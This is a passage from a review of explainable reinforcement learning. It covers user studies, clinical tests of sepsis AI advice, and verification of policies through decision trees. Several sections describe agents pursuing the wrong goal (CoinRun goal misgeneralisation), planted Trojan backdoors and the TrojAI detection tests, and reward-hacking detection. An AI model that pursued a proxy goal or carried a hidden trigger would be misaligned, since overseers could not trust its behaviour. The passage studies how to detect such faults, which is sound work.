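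Scores rose by 9.3 points per game with explanations and 4.6 without them (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But if scores rose in a straight line, these rates and the average scores imply that people with explanations started at about 100 points and finished at about 128, while the others started at about 118 and finished at about 132. The faster improvement may only have been recovery from a worse start, which the explanations may have caused by distracting people at first.

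The clearest result was that people felt less of a bond with the agent when it gave spoken explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their bond with it at 4.65 without explanations, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with speech. The overall difference remained significant after a correction for testing 13 scales, and ratings in the speech group were significantly lower than in each of the other two groups.

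Fernandes and Sardinha think that people hear a spoken intention as a commitment, which this agent could not keep. Its manager selects a subtask afresh at every time step, with no plan that ties it to the last one. One participant who read the text noticed that the agent repeatedly announced one action and then did another. The explanations were faithful in that each correctly reported the current subtask, but they could still mislead anyone who took them as a forecast.

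People may instead have disliked the voice. Each participant's browser generated the speech, so the quality varied, and an unnatural voice could lower the ratings even if the agent did everything it said it would. Several people in the text group also didn't notice the messages until the later games. If they had read them from the start, text might have weakened the bond too, and the cause would be explanations in general rather than speech. The speech group had only ten people, so the result needs repeating. A useful test would give the same voice to an agent that finishes each subtask before selecting another. If the bond recovered, the broken commitments were probably the cause, but if it stayed low, the voice would be a more likely cause.

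Explanations can help teams in this game. Fernandes and Sardinha describe earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a separate model to predict an agent's next moves and showed the predictions to the player. This improved coordination even though the agent was opaque. It also gave players the information about the next few moves that participants in the later study said they wanted.

### Accepting changes that make an agent worse

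Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, measured whether people relied on an agent at the right times, which neither of these teamwork experiments did. They asked participants whether to accept changes to the agent's policy. The agent moved around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and every step. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its moves, and the system then proposed a new policy. To keep the experiment manageable, six policies were trained in advance, and the system proposed the available one that agreed best with the corrections.

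The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Three groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the policies on the board where the participants had just given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group had no choice and was told only that the agent had been updated. The analysis covered 280 people in total.

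Some updates lowered the agent's average score over a fixed set of 18 boards. People who watched a replay on the feedback board correctly rejected these updates 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched the board with the biggest difference.

The replay on the feedback board was accurate, and the people who saw it judged best whether the update had helped on that board, but they wrongly assumed that it had helped elsewhere. Similarly, a supervisor might correct the delivery robot at one fork, see it take the right route there, and approve an update that makes it worse at most other forks.

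At the end, participants chose whether to play one more game themselves or let the agent play it, and they could earn a bonus based on the score. In the group that had seen the biggest differences, people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. No other group showed such a gap, which is good evidence that this kind of demonstration led to better-placed trust. The three groups that saw demonstrations gave similar ratings of overall satisfaction, so this advantage did not show up in the ratings.

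The system used the true scoring rule to find the most revealing board, but designers of a real agent may not know the true rule. If they set the delivery robot's penalty for a fall too low, the system might choose a fork that makes a dangerous update look like an improvement. The board with the biggest difference may also be unusual, so a policy that does very well there could still be worse on average. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing demonstrations may not work in other environments.

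### Doctors and treatment advice

Some of the closest tests with professionals concern sepsis, a life-threatening condition that doctors treat with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, suggests doses of both.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses for patients described on a computer screen. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For the rest, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation that listed the most important features of the patient's data.

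The plain suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice, and the explained suggestion shifted it by 85 ml per hour. Both shifted the vasopressor dose by the same average amount, to two decimal places. The explanations therefore had no noticeable extra influence, and doctors' ratings of their usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some doctors commented that the features listed did not seem medically plausible. Nobody knows the best dose for each patient, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether they were right to follow it.

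*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring well-placed trust by including recommended doses that specialists considered unsafe. The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice. The researchers wrote the advice but presented it as coming from an AI. They showed it with four explanations of types used for reinforcement learning, such as the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives.

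The doctors said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, since the colleague would probably have rejected the advice. Stopping safe advice is not necessarily under-reliance, because a doctor could have good reasons to prefer a different dose.

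Doctors could reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues calculated the influence on each dose as:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 ml per hour, saw advice of 300 and settled on 150 would have an influence score of 50/200, or 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor may therefore recognise a dose as dangerous and still move partway towards it, although the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

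All the doctors saw explanations, so the results cannot show whether explanations helped them reject unsafe advice. Eye-tracking data from 19 of them give some evidence. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that the doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. Almost all of the increase came from looking at the recommendation. The average for each explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a real one. The doctors may have recognised the extreme doses mainly from their own medical knowledge. Explanations might matter more for subtler errors, which this experiment did not include.

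Doctors may also follow only part of the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians saw AI recommendations for sepsis with explanations. The explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI, but they often followed some parts of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying others. Neither a count of accepted and rejected recommendations nor a questionnaire about trust would record these partial decisions.

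### Explanations in working systems

In medicine and telecommunications, there is little documented use of XRL outside experiments. Nagendran and colleagues reported in 2023 that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way, but that few AI systems for supporting medical decisions were active in hospitals. The simulated ward was much more realistic than a computer questionnaire, but it lacked the competing demands of a real ward, and each doctor made only one set of decisions per patient. In practice, doctors would adjust the treatment after seeing how the patient responded, and that response would give them further evidence about the AI's advice.

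The clearest example of real use comes from the telecommunications company Ericsson, whose *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent that saves energy by controlling antennas in a customer's mobile network. Before putting the agent into service, the team used Shapley values to check which network measurements influenced its decisions. Afterwards, they checked whether it was behaving as expected using Autonomous Policy Explanation, a method that answers written questions about the agent's past actions. One answer gave low throughput on a particular layer of the network as one of the conditions under which the agent activates an antenna.

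Ericsson says that the explanations established the customer's trust in moving the agent from a simulator to the live network. This is evidence that people used XRL both to validate an agent and to monitor it in service. But it is the supplier's own account, and it includes no measure of trust and no description of a fault that the explanations revealed. The customer might have accepted the agent because of its performance in simulation, and the account does not show whether the explanations would have led anyone to reject a bad agent.

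Many other projects have a practical purpose but are not yet in practical use. Ericsson describes as research several methods for explaining an agent that tilts antennas. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* also uses a telecommunications case to assess whether its method could work in industry. That method addresses limitations of Autonomous Policy Explanation, which Ericsson used on the live network. Such work can show that explanations are possible for realistic data, but not that an operator makes better decisions with them.

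The roundabout fault that a developer described to Wu and colleagues came from real engineering work. That account is more specific than Ericsson's about what changed, but it concerns developers rather than drivers.

In *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of XRL for mobile networks, Guo, Zhong and colleagues describe large-scale deployment as an open problem and list greater operator trust in field studies as a result still to be achieved. They recommend first running an agent in "shadow" mode, in which the network records the agent's decisions but does not carry them out, while the existing controller stays in charge. Researchers could also use shadow mode to test safely whether operators' trust is well placed. They could show operators the recorded decisions, with explanations for only half of them, and count how many bad decisions the operators caught and how many good ones they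 rejected.

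## Case studies of faults and plans found inside trained agents

Ericsson does not mention any fault that the explanations revealed in its antenna agent. In research on games, explanations have revealed several faults that could not be seen in the agents' scores. Researchers have also looked inside agents for plans and for knowledge that people lack. In all these cases, a finding is most convincing when the researchers then change the game or the network and the agent behaves as they predicted.

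### Hints hidden on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues, who made saliency maps by blurring patches of the screen, tested whether the maps could expose an agent that scores well for the wrong reasons. To create such agents, they added a few pixels to every frame and set their brightness to indicate the most likely move of a strong "expert" agent. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves, which an agent could do by reading the hint pixels and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so these agents had to rely on the game.

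All the agents averaged scores at or above human level in *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. Scrambling the hints to see whether the scores fell would have been a more direct confirmation.

Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched clips of one agent of each kind playing *Breakout*, answered questions, and watched the same clips again with saliency maps.

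| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

When shown the maps, 21 students (67.7%) said the agent with hints mainly used the hint pixels. Only 18 judged the control agent more robust, so at least three noticed the hints without concluding that they were a weakness. Everyone saw the plain clips first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The fault was also unusually easy to see on a map because the hints were a row of dots that had nothing to do with the game.

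*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Olson and colleagues that used a subtler planted fault. A *Space Invaders* agent could not see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% without any explanation to 90% after they saw altered game images that would have changed the agent's choice.

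Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps on agents with no planted fault. Some partly trained *Ms. Pac-Man* agents seemed to follow the appearance of the corridors and ignore the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The missing penalty plausibly explains the behaviour, but they did not add one and retrain the agent to confirm this. They also concluded, without testing it, that a strong *Pong* agent had memorised a winning routine against a predictable opponent, because the map showed that it attended to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. Atrey and colleagues criticised claims of this kind for lacking a follow-up experiment.

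### A Pong agent that follows its opponent

*Pong* turned out to contain another fault. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that make decisions in readable steps:

1. The agent lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour.
2. It calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the ball to its own paddle.
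3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree.

The tree for *Pong* unexpectedly chose moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

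To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible, and the scores of ordinary deep agents fell just as far. Importance maps for the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play, so an engineer would have had no reason to investigate. The maps may have been right to highlight the opponent's paddle, but they could not show what the agents used it for.

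An agent might also fail without the opponent's paddle because it has never seen such a screen. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they count the results from both versions as evidence against the maps. The repair is better evidence. When they removed the opponent from the objects that a SCoBot could consider, the resulting agents could play both ordinary *Pong* and the version with the invisible opponent. The evidence about the SCoBots is therefore strong, since the rule, the failure and the repair all agree. For the deep agents, the evidence is the drop in score, because nobody could read their rules.

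This readability required people to choose the relations in advance and to give the agents almost perfect object positions from the console's memory, so the agents didn't have to work them out from the picture. When the researchers simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and slightly misplaced others, neural networks using the same relations still learned comparable policies in every game except *Kangaroo*.

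*Kangaroo* also shows that a good score can hide an obvious fault. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to stay there and completed no levels. Anyone who watched a single game would notice this without needing a decision tree or a saliency map.

### Editing the network of a CoinRun agent

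*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of an agent by changing its network rather than the game. The agent played *CoinRun*, in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so the agent cannot memorise them. After training, the agent failed about 1 level in 200.

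The researchers wanted to know which objects the network recognised and how each one affected its value estimate, which in this game is roughly the chance of reaching the coin. They were not looking for a particular fault. They traced the estimate back to a hidden layer and grouped that layer's activity into features, most of which matched objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

The researchers used the features to explain individual failures. In one, the agent jumped into a buzzsaw that a moving enemy had briefly covered. The network has no memory, so it could not account for a buzzsaw that was out of view. The network also "hallucinated" at times. Once, its value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step, mainly because it misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw. These explanations seem convincing, but the researchers selected the examples and explained them afterwards.

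Hilton and colleagues edited the network's parameters by hand to remove one feature at a time, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. These edits were a stricter test because they led to a prediction. If the network uses a feature to detect buzzsaws, an agent without that feature should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before.

| Cause of failure | Original network | Without the buzzsaw feature | Without the feature for enemies moving left |
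|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or another cause | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Both predictions were correct. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is less surprising than it looks, because enemies can turn round.

The buzzsaw feature only partly explained how the agent avoided buzzsaws. The edit raised the share of levels in which the agent hit a buzzsaw from 0.37% to 12.76%, but when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the figure was 32.20%. The edit therefore removed (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37), or about 39%, of the agent's ability to avoid them. Further edits removed about 50% before they began to damage other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so an engineer who assumed the feature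 was the whole mechanism would underestimate how well the edited agent could still avoid them.

Hilton and colleagues also found that their method worked better when agents had trained on more varied levels. Two researchers judged what share of each network's features made sense. Averaged over both researchers and two networks, the share was 20% after training on 100 levels and about 84% after training on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the two researchers' figures for one network were 52.5% and 8.75%. Agents trained on 100 levels also completed fewer than 65% of new levels, while those trained on 100,000 completed more than 99%. If the pattern holds elsewhere, features will be hardest to read in agents that have memorised their training levels, which are among the agents that most need inspection.

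### Goal misgeneralisation

In *CoinRun*, the coin always stands at the far right of the level, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to collect the coin or to run to the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that agents might learn the wrong goal, so they trained agents as usual and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

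This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from the delivery robot's fall penalty of 20, where the reward itself was wrong. Suppose the robot earned its reward for reaching the delivery desk, and the desk always stood beside a lift. If the company moved the desk and the robot still drove to the lift, it would have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

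Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, to separate such an agent from one that is merely lost. It compares two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum covers possible goals R, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing that goal. The second covers fixed rules d for acting without a goal. In both, η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and the first sum, p_agent, is on average larger than the second. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

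Even when the coin has moved, the score alone is a poor guide to whether an agent is looking for it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may come only from better dodging.

To find out what their agent was pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall, so they tested the idea by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and continued to the right, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall.

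The part of the network that estimates value and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. In algorithms such as PPO, the value estimate helps train the policy but does not choose the actions, so the two can conflict. Anyone who explained this agent through its value estimate would have predicted that it would stop at the wall. This risk is lower when Q-values are used to explain an agent such as DQN, because DQN chooses its actions by comparing those values.

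The network that Hilton and colleagues analysed has the same fault and also runs past the coin when it is moved. Their analysis had shown that coins contributed to the value estimate, but the coin was at the end of every level they studied, so they could not tell whether the network had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. A detailed and partly confirmed inspection can therefore miss a fault that one change to the game exposes.

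A readable policy may make this kind of fault easier to notice. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree for a grid world in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The misgeneralisation was visible in the tree's rules without specially designed test cases, and randomised levels were available to check it. A revised tree then solved those levels and remained readable. However, the environment was designed to test for this fault, so the researchers knew what to look for.

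More varied training can prevent the fault without any explanation. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Someone still has to realise that the coin's position matters, and an explanation could help with that.

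### Reading and changing a plan

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from a network's activity. Let g be a list of numbers describing the activity at some point in the network. For each possible answer k, the probe learns a list of weights wₖ, calculates a score and picks the answer with the highest one:

score for k = wₖ · g

The dot means the probe multiplies each number in g by the matching weight and adds the results. Suppose the delivery robot's activity at a fork is g = (2, 1), and a probe has learned the weights (1, −0.5) for "will use the ramp" and (−1, 1) for "won't use the ramp". The scores are 1.5 and −1, so the probe predicts that the robot will use the ramp.

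A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the robot may not use it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. This does not show which concepts determine the program's moves. To find out, researchers can change the activity. In the robot's case, adding the weights for "won't use the ramp" to its activity gives (1, 2), and the scores become 0 and 1. If the robot then takes the long route, the activity that the probe reads probably helps to determine the route.

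*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used both steps to look for a plan in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game to simulate moves with. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more puzzles when they have extra time to compute before acting. This suggested planning, but a set of complicated habits could have the same effect.

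The network stores 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained one kind of probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either kind could also predict "never". They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The probes did far better than others given the game board instead of the network's activity. This comparison matters because a probe might otherwise compute the answer itself.

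When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route was blocked. The predictions became more accurate while the agent had to wait for five moves, as they should if the agent was improving a plan.

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction to a square at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, and repeated it with random weights of similar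 size.

| Path changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | From the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights diverted the agent surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from set to set, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough. The probes' weights worked much better in every layer. The agent also went on to solve the puzzle, which a badly damaged network could hardly do. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map or a probe alone could give.

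This evidence still concerns a choice between two routes in levels the researchers designed. In ordinary levels, the plans the probes read often had flaws, such as a missing arrow. The researchers also guessed correctly that the agent would store its plan square by square, which suits both the game and this type of network. The same inspection might have missed planning in an agent that represented its plans differently. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

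Interventions also have problems, because changing one part of a network alters the conditions in which the rest operates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed with language models that a standard intervention test can rank one explanation above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. The Sokoban result is less exposed to this problem because it depends on what the agent did over a whole level.

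### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Bush and colleagues had to choose in advance which concepts to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to find concepts that people did not already have, so they could not start from a list. They suspected that AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human, had learned concepts that people could be taught.

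AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the activity of its network along the continuation it preferred with the activity along a worse one, and looked for a vector v that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activity after t moves of the worse one. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. If AlphaZero prefers a continuation because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

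This produced many candidate concepts. To check whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the rest because activity from human games could account for them about as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games.

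Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
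|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop naturally. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, which later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen.

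What the grandmasters learned is harder to determine. After seeing dozens of strange but strong moves, they may have started to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that top players are less prone to it because they search for hidden ideas anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions could have settled the question. The researchers did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from those chosen for a concept. Only four grandmasters took part, each studying different concepts, and the researchers themselves call the human result a proof of concept.

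Even so, this is some of the best evidence that XRL can serve discovery, the purpose that Krajna and colleagues add to its usual aims. The puzzles tested how well the players handled positions they had not seen, but not whether they won more games. No one had to put the concepts into words, which the researchers found hard to do without oversimplifying.

### How often an inspection misses a fault

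Case studies can show that an inspection can find a fault, but not how often it would. They usually report successes, since an inspection that finds nothing seldom leads to a paper. In several of the cases above, the researchers had also planted the fault or chosen an environment likely to produce it. The *Pong* agent is the clearest exception. An engineer with a new agent doesn't know whether it has a fault, let alone which kind, and the *CoinRun* network shows how easily a careful inspection can miss one.

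To measure how often this happens, inspectors need a mixture of faulty and sound agents without being told which is which. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran such tests for Trojans, hidden faults that an attacker plants in a network and sets off with a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran the teams' detectors on networks withheld from the teams. Some rounds used reinforcement learning agents, and others used image or language models. Across the programme, working backwards from a network to its trigger was arguably the most successful approach. Searching the network's parameters for statistical anomalies was faster, but became much less effective on large, complex networks.

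The teams' task was narrower than an engineer's, because they knew what type of fault to look for and their detectors only had to pick out the tampered networks, without explaining anything. A detector built for Trojans might well miss the fault in a delivery robot that had learned to drive to the lift, because the robot would contain no Trojan.

Rachum and colleagues propose a test that does involve explanations. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes code receives a faulty agent and one XRL method, and tries to repair the agent without being told what is wrong. The faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a traffic light controller that has never seen rush hour. The benchmark scores the repair by the agent's performance P:

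repair score = (P after repair − P when faulty) / (P without the fault − P when faulty)

The method's score counts only the improvement over a repair attempted without an explanation. Suppose a faulty delivery robot has an average return of 2 and a sound one has 6. If the programmer raises the return to 4 without an explanation and to 5 with one, the repair scores are 0.5 and 0.75, so the explanation adds 0.25.

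Rachum and colleagues have not yet run the benchmark, but they expect some methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is unrelated to the cause. Work on language models gives some reason for caution, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for reading a network's internals give automated investigators no clear advantage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a blind design for language models, withholding the planted biases from its detectors.

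EvalXRL would still not test whether an engineer can tell if an agent is faulty, because every agent in it is faulty and the programmer knows that. Adding sound agents would show how often an explanation leads someone to "repair" an agent that works. The planned environments are also simplified, which is a common limitation. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that research on the internal causes of sequential decisions has been limited to toy environments or static settings, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

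## Proofs about policies that people can read

An inspection covers only the situations people think to examine, which is why the *CoinRun* agent's wrong goal stayed hidden until researchers moved the coin. A mathematical proof is the strictest form of validation because it covers every situation in a stated range. Proofs about large neural networks are very hard to obtain, so researchers convert the networks into decision trees or rules, which a computer can check and a person may be able to read. Trees are the most common choice, used in 17 of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières lists.

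### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Trees are difficult to train on a task directly. On the cart-pole problem, an earlier method that did so scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER uses the trained network as a teacher:

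1. Let the current policy play several episodes. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. In every state reached, record what the network would do, and add these records to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the records, choosing a state more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set.
5. Return to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in a final comparison.

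The tree has to act during training because its mistakes lead to situations the network never encounters. Suppose a tree steers the delivery robot towards the edge of the ramp. The network always keeps the robot in the middle, so its own trips contain no examples of how to recover. VIPER lets the tree steer off course, then records the action the network would take from there.

The weight in step 3 is the difference between the return the network expects and the return after the worst possible action:

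weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the network chooses every action. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, VIPER's weight equals the measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, so it is again 1 at the robot's fork and 19 on the ramp. If the two states are equally common in the records, VIPER will draw the ramp 19 times as often as the fork.

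The weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, counting both questions and final actions, to play the Atari game *Pong* perfectly. The same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. But the trees are smaller partly because they neglect decisions that matter little to the return. A tree could steer the robot flawlessly, choose the wrong route at the fork, and lose only 1 point. Anyone who used that tree to learn how much risk the network takes would get the wrong answer.

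### Properties proved for the trees

Bastani and colleagues checked four trees, each for a different property.

| Task | Size of tree | Property | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified *Pong* | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | The ball must start in the upper half of the screen and move fast enough vertically |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays close to upright | Ten time steps, with simplified physics |
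| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 nodes | The system returns to its target after a small disturbance | A small region around the target, with approximate physics |
| Atari *Pong* | 769 nodes | Small changes in the input do not change the action | Five randomly chosen states |

In the simplified *Pong* used for the proof, a wall replaces the opponent, and the ball bounces without losing speed. Each branch of the tree applies to a region of states, and within each region simple linear equations give the next state. The researchers could therefore write the game, over a fixed number of steps, as one logical formula. They only had to follow the ball for one round trip of at most 40 steps, because if every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there, the same argument applies to every later trip.

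They gave the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a statement false. The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers traced the failure to a region where the tree made a clearly bad move, and added a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer move there. Z3 then found no more failures. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

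This is a complete example of validation followed by refinement. The proof attempt revealed a fault that 50 games had missed, and the form of the policy made it easy to repair. The original network had 600 neurons, according to a poster by Bastani and colleagues, and nobody could have corrected it by adding one rule.

In the cart-pole work, a tree with a perfect score was not stable, meaning that it did not bring the system back to its target. The network it imitated was not stable either. The reward required only that the pole not fall. The researchers could extract a stable tree only after they replaced the network with a conventional engineering controller as the teacher.

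They had no equations for Atari *Pong*, so they could not prove that the tree would win. They checked its robustness instead, which depends only on the policy. The check took less than three seconds for each of the five states. On a comparable neural network, Reluplex, then a leading tool for checking such networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

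None of these proofs covers the teacher network. The fault in the simplified *Pong* tree was absent from the original network, and the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. A proof that the tree never loses would apply only if the tree replaced the network. Even a surrogate that agrees with the network in 99% of states might differ from it in exactly the states where the network is dangerous.

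### Shields that explain what they block

Another approach keeps the neural network and proves something about a filter around it. This filter, called a shield, blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold and lets the agent choose among the rest. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that shields are usually large lookup tables, and therefore almost as hard to understand as the networks they restrict, and present a way to explain shields.

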